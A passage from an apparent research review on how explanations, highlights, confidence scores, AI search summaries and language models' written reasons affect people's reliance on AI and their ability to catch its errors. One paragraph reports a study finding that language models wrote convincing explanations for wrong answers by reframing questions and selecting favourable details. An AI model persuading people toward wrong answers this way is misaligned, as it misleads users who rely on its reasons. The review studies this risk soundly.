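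When money was at stake, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if their chance of being right exceeded 50%. In the second experiment, people with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 under these rules. If that figure is read as a probability, they expected to gain almost 5 cents per answer. They were right on 17% of the questions and declined 2%, which works out to a loss of about 6 cents per question. People without AI lost only about 1 cent per question. As in the cost-benefit model of checking, people with AI chose sensibly given what they believed, but they overestimated their chance of being right.

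Money made people somewhat more cautious. In the third experiment, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions when money was involved, down from 5.3. They also declined to answer more often and gave more correct answers when they had the AI. This suggests that people can still question an AI's answer when they have a reason to, though most of the effect on "I don't know" answers remained.

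The results on information gathering are suggestive at best. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone checked the AI's answer elsewhere. Consulting the AI was itself a way of gathering information, and people chose to do it on most questions. The experiments show that a single answer was enough to make almost everyone feel ready to commit. They leave open whether this would happen to the same extent with an AI that is usually right, when committing would often be sensible.

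An explanation can also make people less sure of themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments on metacognition, people's judgment of their own thinking. In one, 149 German estate agents were asked to predict the listing prices of flats, and in the other, 200 finance and insurance professionals were asked to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants rated their confidence in their own ability, then made the prediction themselves or delegated it to an AI. Half had seen an explanation of the AI's overall logic beforehand, with graphs of how each factor affected its predictions and three examples.

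The explanation brought people's confidence closer to their performance. They delegated more often and made better choices about what to delegate. The effect appeared mainly when the explanation showed participants that the AI weighed the factors differently than they did, and they then became less overconfident. For example, a loan officer might see that the AI gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client, and wonder whether she assesses new clients as well as she had thought.

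Unlike a paragraph attached to an answer, this explanation could not persuade participants that a particular answer was right, because they saw it before any of the cases and did not learn the AI's predictions until the end. It gave them a reason to question their own judgment, whereas the answers in the film experiments removed the need to do so. But the professionals responded to their doubts by handing the task over, and the experiments did not test whether they would have looked for more evidence. Someone who becomes less confident in their own judgment may also check the AI less, because they feel less able to dispute its answer.

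### Choosing not to see the explanation

People may also decline an explanation to avoid learning what it says. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied people who used an AI's predictions of default risk to decide on loans for a private lender. According to the experiment's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants choose whether to approve one or both of two real loans of $10,000. Some participants received a bonus regardless of the outcome. Others received one only if the loans were repaid, which aligned their incentives with the lender's.

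The explanations could reveal that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the lender the most money. When their own bonus depended on repayment, participants sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. According to a third-party summary, Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation than participants with a fixed bonus.

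Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. A person who does not know that the AI discriminates can follow it and collect the bonus with a clear conscience. The avoidance faded when the explanation was presented as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden, which supports this interpretation. Reading the explanation would have taken about the same time and effort in those versions, so effort alone cannot explain the result.

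These participants passed up information because of what it might oblige them to do, not because they felt they knew enough. A persuasive explanation can't keep people from seeking information in this way, since they never see it. In a second experiment, participants offered too little for explanations that would have improved their decisions when combined with what they already knew. They seem not to have thought through how they would use the explanations, which is a more innocent reason for neglecting them.

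### AI summaries in search engines

Search engines offer records of far more people in more natural conditions. Many now put an AI-written answer above the list of links, and a user who reads it may see no need to open a link. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) examined browsing during March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to let the researchers monitor their devices. About 18% of the searches produced an "AI Overview", Google's name for these answers.

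| What people did next | No AI Overview | AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 15% | 8% |
| Ended the browsing session | 16% | 26% |

Only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source it cited. This looks like early stopping on a large scale, but the study was observational, so the researchers didn't control who saw a summary. Google decided that partly by the kind of search, and longer searches and those phrased as questions were more likely to produce one. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound would probably leave soon after getting the answer, with or without AI.

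The associations remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each search and for differences between users. For searches without a verb, the odds of ending the session were about 60% higher when there was an AI Overview, but only about 20% higher if the search also began with a question word. The adjustment covers only measured differences, and the researchers do not claim that the summaries caused people to leave. They also collected the search pages in April, some weeks after the searches, so a few people may have seen a different page when they searched.

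A randomized experiment avoids the first problem because chance decides who sees a summary. With enough people, the two groups will be alike in what they search for and how patient they are, so any large difference in behaviour must come from the summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, report such an experiment with 37,561 *Washington Post* readers in October and November 2024. All of them searched the newspaper's archive and saw the usual list of articles, and some also saw an AI answer above the list that cited up to five articles.

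The AI answers did not make readers more likely to leave. In both groups, about 21% of searches ended the session. What changed was how people continued:

| What readers did after a search | Change with AI answers |
|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 21 points lower |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 5 points lower |
| Opened an article cited in the AI answer | 14 points higher |
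| Searched again without opening an article | 11 points higher |

Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles each. A researcher who looked only at individual searches would have concluded that people were reading less. Readers may have searched more because the answers made them curious, or because the answers didn't satisfy them.

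The two studies differ in setting as well as method, so the experiment does not show that the Google result is wrong. People who search a newspaper's archive have already chosen to read the news and may be in no hurry, while people use Google for errands and quick facts, for which one answer may be enough. The experiment also recorded only what readers did on the *Post*'s site, so it missed any checking elsewhere.

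Neither set of records shows whether people stopped too early. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) addresses this problem for search pages. Some people leave without clicking because they have already found what they wanted, which the paper calls "good abandonment", but people who give up in frustration leave the same record. The paper proposes a method that learns to tell the two cases apart by training on complete search sessions that human reviewers have judged. A similar review of sessions with AI summaries would also have to establish whether the summary was correct, since a user can leave satisfied with a wrong answer.

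The two search studies and the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues all compare people who had an AI's answer with people who did not. An explanation may add to the answer's effect or work against it, for instance by citing articles that readers can open. To measure the explanation's effect in a search engine, a company would have to show everyone the same AI answer and vary only the accompanying reasons or links, as Kim and colleagues did with Theta.

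## How highlighted and emphasized details steer reading and interpretation

Clicks and viewing time measure how much people look at, but not how they interpret it. Salient cues are details that the display makes prominent, such as a highlight, a colour, a percentage or a confident tone. They can lead readers to study a marked sentence and skim the rest, or suggest a conclusion before they start reading, as "95% confident" does. They can also change how much weight readers give to a fact they would have seen anyway.

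### Reading with highlights and confidence values

After their experiment on medical articles, Qu and colleagues interviewed the 30 participants about how they had read the articles. Each participant had judged 12 articles with only the text and 12 with confidence values and highlights, and half had started with each version. All had or were working towards a graduate degree in a science- or technology-related field, but only eight had a background in biomedical science.

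| Average result | Text only | With confidence values and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Agreement with the classifier's label | 58.3% | 58.6% |
| Confidence in own decisions (1 to 7) | 3.70 | 5.17 |
| Feeling of understanding the predictions (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 5.33 |
| Time per article | 105 seconds | 120 seconds |

Participants became much more confident, but neither their accuracy nor their agreement with the classifier changed significantly. They also took significantly longer, which seems inconsistent with the idea that explanations simply make people stop sooner. Qu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the extra time. Some participants spent time working out what the cues meant and whether to trust them. Others made up their own minds first and then used the cues to double-check. Some read the article more carefully when the confidence value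 was low and few sentences were highlighted.

The interviews suggest that the cues changed where participants put their effort more than they reduced it. Twenty-one participants used the cues to judge how hard a case would be, and expected to spend less time on an article with a high confidence value or many bright highlights. Eight said the cues affected how they read, such as whether they read closely or skimmed for keywords. Sixteen said the highlights influenced which sentences they read first, which they spent longest on, or whether they read the others at all. Eleven thought the highlights made them faster, although the average time went up.

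Skimming the cases that look easy makes sense if confidence values reliably indicate which labels are right. Participants couldn't judge this because nobody told them how accurate the classifier was or whether their answers were correct. Some said they had accepted wrong labels because the confidence value was high and the highlights included relevant words. Two rejected correct labels because the confidence was only around 60%.

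Some participants may also have misread the confidence percentage. An introductory video had explained that values near 50% meant the system was highly unsure, but three participants did not feel that such a value supported their decision to reject a label. Qu and colleagues think they may have read 50% as "somewhat confident". The classifier assigned a topic only when its confidence exceeded 50%, so a value just above that was the weakest support a label could have. The mistake is understandable, though, because such a value filled half of a bar that ran from 0 to 100%.

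Low confidence scores could also lead people to ignore the highlights. Two participants did this, reasoning that the system did not deserve attention when its confidence was low. But the highlighted sentences may still have been the most relevant ones in the article, and readers most need to find those when the prediction is doubtful.

Twenty-five participants also used the highlights to question a label, for example when a highlighted sentence described future research rather than the study itself. Sixteen used them to learn about the topic, and some searched the web for an unfamiliar term because it appeared in a highlighted sentence.

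### First impressions of the system

A confidence value gives people a first impression of a single case. They also form a first impression of the system, which may influence how they treat its later answers. Psychologists call it anchoring when a judgment stays too close to whatever came first.

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked people to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules. People used an AI tool that searched cooking videos for particular actions, such as washing a carrot. Everyone checked the same rules, but some people started with rules the tool handled well and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses.

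People who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, because they relied on it too much. They overrelied on the tool even though they had a more accurate picture of its strengths than the other group, who underestimated what it could do.

Some of this would happen even if people weighed all their experience equally. Anyone who has just seen a run of correct answers has reason to expect another, and will be less alert when the difficult cases arrive. But if people weighed their experience equally, both groups should have had similar opinions of the tool once they had checked all the rules. Trattner's formula for perceived reliability, for instance, depends only on the number of correct verdicts, not their order. The lasting difference in opinion is therefore better evidence of anchoring than the errors are, although participants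 chose their own searches and may not have seen exactly the same results.

In *User Profiling in Human-AI Design*, Nourani, Hashky and Ragan (2024) again created good or bad first impressions, but also grouped participants by their existing beliefs and attitudes about technology. They conclude that surveying users in this way could help designers reduce such biases by tailoring designs to different users.

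### What readers miss in the unmarked text

As Bansal and colleagues suggested, readers may overlook words that aren't highlighted. *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested highlights on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. First, 54 people judged whether each comment was toxic. Then 480 other crowd workers each read 48 comments and guessed what share of those people had called each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. The highlights marked words that a model classified as toxic, so a comment that the model classified as harmless usually had none.

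Eighty people worked under each of the conditions below.

| What participants saw | Correct range chosen | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments judged toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Comment and highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Comment and AI prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Comment, AI prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

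Highlights shown without a prediction made people miss significantly more toxic comments and raise significantly fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed either effect. But most AI tools also show a prediction. When participants saw one, adding highlights raised the share of toxic comments they missed by only 2.2 percentage points, which may have been due to chance.

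Carton and colleagues infer that people concentrated on the highlighted words and neglected the rest of the comment. The study did not record where anyone looked, however, and participants may instead have read everything and taken the absence of highlights as a sign that the comment was harmless. When participants were also shown the model's prediction, highlights tended to make them agree less often when it called a comment toxic and more often when it called one harmless, so they questioned the evidence they could see but were less inclined to ask whether the model had missed something.

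The highlights also saved time. Seeing a prediction added nearly two seconds per comment, presumably because people had to reconcile it with their own view, and adding highlights removed that delay. Carton and colleagues suggest that when speed is unimportant, it may be better to leave out the highlights so that people have to work through disagreements with the AI. Other kinds of explanation may work better for this task. In *BiasX* (2023), written explanations helped people detect subtly toxic posts.

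### Where marked images help

Researchers have also studied highlighting in images, using heatmaps and similar markings called saliency maps. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of these maps. Of the 47 that compared them with no explanation, 55% reported some benefit, 30% reported some harm, and 70% reported no effect on at least one measure or in at least one condition. A study could count in all three groups. The percentages don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

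Some of the harms of saliency maps resemble those found with text. In one study, the maps led medical experts to see disease in normal images. In another, chess players missed important features of a position when the map did not mark them.

The maps were most consistently useful for finding flaws in the AI itself. Like LIME's word lists for the newsgroup classifier, they helped people notice that a classifier was relying on something irrelevant. In interviews, AI developers also said they used the maps to form and test ideas about what a model had learned. But developers who had found one apparent problem in a few examples sometimes stopped looking for others.

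Maps also helped people learn to tell similar categories apart, such as closely related species. Learners who saw maps as feedback during training were more accurate in a later test. But when people classified images with the AI's help, maps rarely improved their performance over seeing the AI's answer alone. In the studies where maps did help people classify images, they did so only when the AI was right, whereas people judging the AI itself benefited mostly when it was wrong.

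Müller explains the pattern by noting that a map shows where the important part of an image is, but not what to conclude from it. In one study, maps did not help people guess the ages of faces, presumably because people already knew that wrinkles mattered but not how to estimate an age from them. The factory workers who inspected circuit boards were in a better position because they could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one.

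### Misreading the highlights

All of this assumes that people understand what a highlight means. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word shaded a darker red the more it had mattered to the model. For each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one particular word had been to the model.

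The researchers assigned the shades at random, so the words gave no information about the right rating. Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Participants also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words in short sentences and words with strongly positive or negative meanings also received higher ratings.

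The last of these effects suggests that people's ratings partly reflected which words they would have considered important themselves. One participant rated a full stop at only 3, although it was highlighted in red, because they could not see why a full stop would matter. That reaction is natural, but it can defeat the purpose of the highlight, because someone checking a model that relies on punctuation needs to know that it does.

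Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 speakers, using sentences from a fact-checking task, and then in English with 60 people, using shades calculated from a real model. Word length distorted the ratings in all three experiments. The position of a word in the sentence mattered only in German. The effect of positive and negative words did not reappear in the second English experiment, and the researchers did not test it in German. The evidence that people substitute their own opinions therefore comes more from participants' comments than from their ratings.

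The third experiment also tested two remedies. Replacing the shading with a small bar chart eliminated the effect of word length, because every word then had the same space for its bar. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected errors stopped a gradual drift in the ratings over the session, but it replaced the word-length distortion with a different one. Since participants made no decisions about the reviews, the experiments don't show how much such misreadings matter in practice.

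### Giving one fact more weight

A user who understands an explanation correctly may still give too much weight to one part of it. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) measured this in *Expl(AI)ned* by estimating how strongly people's decisions depended on each fact they saw, with and without an explanation.

In the first experiment, 607 members of the public played the role of investors in a game. An investor starts with 10 units of money and can keep them or hand them to a borrower. If the borrower repays, the investor ends up with 20 units, and otherwise with nothing. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

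The experiment had three rounds. Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers alone. They then made 20 decisions with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and some also saw how much each trait had contributed to the prediction. Finally, they made decisions about the first ten borrowers again without the AI. They received no feedback in between.

The AI relied most on competitiveness, which counted against repayment, and patience, which counted in favour. An explanation showing this made participants' decisions depend more than three times as strongly on competitiveness and almost twice as strongly on patience. Agreeableness, which they had at first considered most important, hardly affected the AI's predictions, and its influence on their decisions fell by 45%. The explanation also reduced the prediction's influence on their decisions by 27%, although participants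 with and without explanations expected the AI to be about equally accurate.

These changes made their decisions worse:

| Correct decisions | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First round, no AI | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| Second round, with AI | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Third round, no AI | 62.7% | 56.5% |

In the second round, the loss came from highly competitive borrowers whom the AI expected to repay. Participants who saw explanations wrongly refused to invest in 46.5% of these cases, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction.

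Participants who saw a long bar against the borrower and refused to invest were probably counting competitiveness twice. The AI had already taken it into account when it predicted that these borrowers would repay, and the other traits had outweighed it. The result was under-reliance, whereas critics of explanations usually fear over-reliance. A prominent detail can persuade people to reject a correct prediction when the detail points the other way.

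The explanations still influenced participants after the AI was gone. In the third round, participants gave competitiveness and patience much more weight than at the start, but went back to relying on agreeableness as before. Only the changes that agreed with their original beliefs lasted. However, the game was deliberately abstract, and few people have firm ideas about how competitiveness relates to repaying a stranger. People who know their subject might be harder to influence.

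### What experts learn from an explanation

Bauer and colleagues tested this in their second experiment with 153 professionals from the German property industry, who estimated asking prices for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green Party. Before and after the main task, the experts estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the price per square metre. During the main task, some worked alone, some saw an AI's price prediction, and some saw both the prediction and how many euros each feature had contributed to it.

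Experts who worked alone or saw only predictions changed their estimates of a feature's effect by about €165 on average. Those who saw explanations changed them by €299. Bauer and colleagues describe the change as a weighted average:

later belief = α × earlier belief + (1 − α) × explanation

The closer α is to 1, the more firmly a person holds to their earlier belief. Explanations shifted about a quarter of the weight from the earlier belief to the AI's figure. If an expert thought a balcony added €200 and the explanation showed €600, a shift of that size would raise the expert's estimate by €100.

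How far the experts moved depended on whether the explanation agreed with them about the direction of the effect. The table shows the estimated weight they gave to the AI's figure:

| Expert's confidence in the earlier belief | Explanation disagreed on direction | Explanation agreed on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The difference was statistically significant only for beliefs that the experts had held with high confidence. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it supports an existing belief than when it contradicts it. Some of this bias may be reasonable, since an expert who is sure that balconies raise prices has reason to distrust an AI that calculates the opposite. But then the AI cannot correct an expert who is confidently wrong, and an explanation that agrees with the mistake will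 strengthen it.

The experts also applied what they had learned to another city. At the end, each estimated without any help the price of one flat in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The AI had linked Green voters to higher prices in Frankfurt and Cologne. When the Chemnitz flat was in a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations gave an average of €3,140 per square metre, compared with €4,752 among those who had worked alone. When the district had many Green voters, they gave €6,092, compared with €5,231, though the evidence for this difference was weaker.

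The size of these differences is doubtful. The explanations had attributed only about €600 to a low share of Green voters, far less than the €1,612 gap between the two groups. Each expert priced only one flat in Chemnitz, so every average comes from a small number of people. The experts who had seen explanations were also not significantly less accurate in Chemnitz than the others. Still, the direction of both differences suggests that a reason shown for one prediction can influence decisions the AI was never intended for.

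### When a reason contradicts what people believe

In the investment game, the reason that misled people agreed with what they already believed. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reason that contradicts people's beliefs can also mislead them. In the paper's account, an AI's prediction implies a view of cause and effect that may conflict with the user's own. Without an explanation, the user may not notice the conflict. A short list of reasons makes it obvious, and the user then concentrates on the disputed reason and neglects the others.

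One study took place in a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors have to assess each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. An AI rated the risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could change the rating. At three job centres, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and a risk score. At three others, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that had contributed most. The researchers later checked who had remained unemployed.

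The conflict was over college education. Other things being equal, the AI tended to rate graduates as higher risks, while counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower graduates' ratings. Wan and colleagues inferred from this that counsellors as a group thought a degree protected people from long unemployment, but they did not ask individual counsellors.

The analysis covers 5,728 cases that the AI rated as high risk. When college education, the disputed reason, was not among the main reasons, counsellors who saw explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. When it was, the gap was 10.4 points wider. Most of that drop came from cases in which counsellors changed the AI's rating. The estimates imply that, when college education was a main reason, changed ratings were about 19 points less accurate with explanations than without, and unchanged ratings about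 7 points less accurate.

Counsellors who saw the disputed reason were also less confident when they changed the rating and more confident when they kept it. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that the counsellors had noticed the conflict. The study did not record what counsellors looked at, so it cannot confirm that they neglected the other five reasons.

This is rare evidence from real decisions with known outcomes, but the researchers assigned whole job centres to the two groups, and with only six centres, other differences between them could account for part of the result. The experiment also ran from October 2019 to June 2020, so many of these people were looking for work during the pandemic, when graduates may have fared unusually well or badly.

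The same conflict could improve decisions if counsellors knew something that the model did not, such as that a local employer had just started hiring graduates. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an organisation cannot tell beforehand whether showing the disagreement will help or harm. They recommend telling staff why the model links a feature to higher risk and, afterwards, which of their own and the AI's assessments were wrong. The counsellors in the experiment had received no such feedback.

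## Do a language model's written reasons help people find its errors?

A developer has to add software that analyses the prediction model to show highlights or weights, but a chatbot usually gives reasons for its answers even when the user doesn't ask. Those reasons can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that language models asked to explain incorrect answers wrote convincing explanations, often by reframing the question or selecting details that favoured the wrong answer.

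Participants in a study by Sun, Wei and colleagues (*Seeing the Reasoning*, 2026) said they used a model's written reasons mainly to check its output and decide how far to trust it. This can work only if the reasons for a wrong answer look different from the reasons for a right one, or contain something the reader can test.

### Explanations or passages for checking facts

An early experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. Eighty crowd workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims, which were meant to fool readers, and each claim took at least two Wikipedia sentences to verify.

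The participants were split into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had retrieved. A third saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that the model had written from the same paragraphs. A fourth saw both the explanation and the paragraphs, and the fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The model's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

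| What participants saw | Correct judgments, claims the model got right | Correct judgments, claims the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with paragraphs, compared with 59% with neither. They also took one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with paragraphs. But when the model was wrong, people who read its explanation were right less often than if they had guessed. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many wrote that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew too little about the subject to question it.

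Whether explanations or paragraphs help people more therefore depends on how often the model is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people would judge more cases correctly with explanations whenever the model's accuracy exceeded about 70%. If the model were right 95% of the time, people would be correct in about 84% of cases with explanations and 78% with paragraphs, but those shown explanations would still miss about two-thirds of the model's errors.

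Everyone in this experiment who saw the verdict also saw an explanation, so the verdict may have caused some or all of the harm. Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not help significantly, although people given both took as long as those given only the paragraphs.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues compared similar aids using GPT-OSS 20B, a small model from 2025. The 162 participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply that people accepted roughly 26% of the wrong answers with the full article, 19% with three retrieved paragraphs, and 60% with a written explanation. People with explanations also accepted nearly all of the right answers, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly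 between the groups.

The explanations reduced accuracy most when the answer was a list or a summary. For short answers, such as a location, the type of aid made no significant difference to accuracy. A reader can confirm a location from one sentence, but needs more than that to check a summary of the whole article.

The researchers probably increased the harm by telling participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. They had actually asked the model to justify the answer it was given, although it sometimes objected anyway. People have good reason to accept an answer if they believe an independent reviewer has approved it. The result may not apply to a second model that really does check the answer, but AI reviewers can be swayed too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), plausible explanations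 made AI judges less likely to reject answers, whether right or wrong.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In both experiments, people who saw only the explanation had no other text to check it against. Explanations might help more when the question itself contains everything needed to check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues tested written reasons on two such tasks, one visual and one verbal, with science and engineering students.

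The visual task was to choose the missing panel in a grid of abstract shapes. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either its written reasons or a heatmap. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. Seeing the explanation significantly increased their confidence but did not improve their accuracy, which was then 48.8%.

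In the second experiment, 100 students worked in five groups of 20. One group had no help, and the other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with written reasons, a heatmap, or a probability for every option. The AI got six of the ten puzzles right. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that students rejected in favour of the correct one. Students recovered from 16.2% of the errors when they had written reasons and from 37.5% when they had probabilities.

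The differences between the four kinds of support just missed statistical significance (p = .055), although that gap looks large. The comparison also mixes two AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, wrote the reasons, while a network built for these puzzles produced the probabilities, and each group worked on puzzles chosen to suit its system. Students who saw Claude's reasons may have recovered less often because Claude's errors were on harder puzzles. The paper first appeared as *The Persuasion Paradox*, and its August 2026 revision has a more cautious title, which suits this evidence better.

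Written reasons did much better in the third experiment, where 80 students answered ten law-school admission questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, reasons and probabilities, and six of its ten answers were right. The experts' reasons came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Students' accuracy | Right AI answers followed | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
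| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Language model's reasons | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's reasons | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw the model's reasons were significantly more accurate than every other group, and they were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. The evidence on error recovery is less reliable because the paper prints the same test result for accuracy and for recovery, and one of them is probably a copying error. Even with the model's reasons, students failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

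Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to check when it is about a passage than when it is about shapes. A reader can compare an argument about a passage with the passage itself, because both use the same words, but has to translate an argument about shapes back into a picture first. The probabilities were also less informative for the law-school questions, because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

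The instructions to the models differed too. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude for the logic behind its best choice. For the law-school questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four options. Students could therefore read the model's comment on the right answer even when it had chosen a wrong one. The two tasks differed in so many ways that the experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

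### Arguments for and against an answer

The fact-checking experiment gives some evidence that reading arguments for both sides of a claim helps people find the model's errors. When the model was wrong, people who read both sides were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who read the usual explanation. When the model was right, those who read both sides were less accurate, at 73% compared with 87%. They also never saw the model's verdict, which may explain part of both differences.

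Most readers shown two arguments chose between them by judging which sounded stronger. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. The model's argument for the claim only repeated that he ranked third, while its argument against gave his correct rank, fifth. A reader who does not know the rankings has no way to choose between the two. In about a quarter of cases, both arguments reached the same conclusion, even though the researchers had asked for opposite ones, and people sensibly adopted it.

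*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested arguments for and against an AI's answer alongside more common kinds of explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recruited high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an argument, but the researchers expected few of them to be able to solve the problems. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, which produces a reasoning trace. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

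| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |

People who saw only an argument in favour of the model's answer accepted both right and wrong answers more often than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw arguments for and against also accepted more right answers, but they accepted the fewest wrong ones, and the researchers single out this format as the most helpful for telling right answers from wrong. However, this group accepted wrong answers only seven percentage points less often than the group with no explanation. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

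How much people already knew seemed to matter. Those who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with arguments for and against. Those who thought they could solve the problem given time did better with the arguments, judging 64.0% correctly, compared with 47.4% with no explanation. An argument against a correct answer may create doubt in people who didn't need help, although these subgroups were even smaller.

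### Reasoning traces and how to lay them out

In the same experiment, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, and accepted more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with arguments for and against. These results are more favorable to traces than the conclusions of Palod and colleagues, who warn that traces can hinder people from detecting wrong answers.

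Traces seem to have helped when they were unconvincing. In the 43.5% of cases where people found the trace unhelpful for understanding the AI's answer, they accepted only about a third of the answers, and two-thirds of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were correct just 55.8% of the time. A muddled trace can therefore be a useful warning, but a clear one is little evidence that the answer is right. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the full traces, and summarising may remove some of the muddle.

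In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether a better layout would help people find a faulty step. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats and kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six. They then planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty students looked for errors and later chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

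| Format | Errors noticed | Faulty step identified | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| A plan, then the solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
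| A series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| A general template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

(The remaining five students saw no difference or were unsure. "Noticed" includes answers of "I cannot determine", and the next column covers only students who named a step.)

The most popular format began with a plan, but students who used it often blamed the wrong step. Plain step-by-step reasoning was better for locating errors and had the fewest false alarms. Lim and colleagues emphasise the false alarms, but the best and worst formats differed on that measure by only three responses. The results for locating errors are stronger evidence that the most popular format may not be the most useful, though only two more students chose it than the next most popular format.

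Students noticed more than 90% of the planted errors in every format, far more than people caught in the other experiments. The task made this easier because students saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could compare solutions. They were also asked to point to a faulty step. Someone reading a single chatbot answer has neither advantage.

### Missing steps and confident wording

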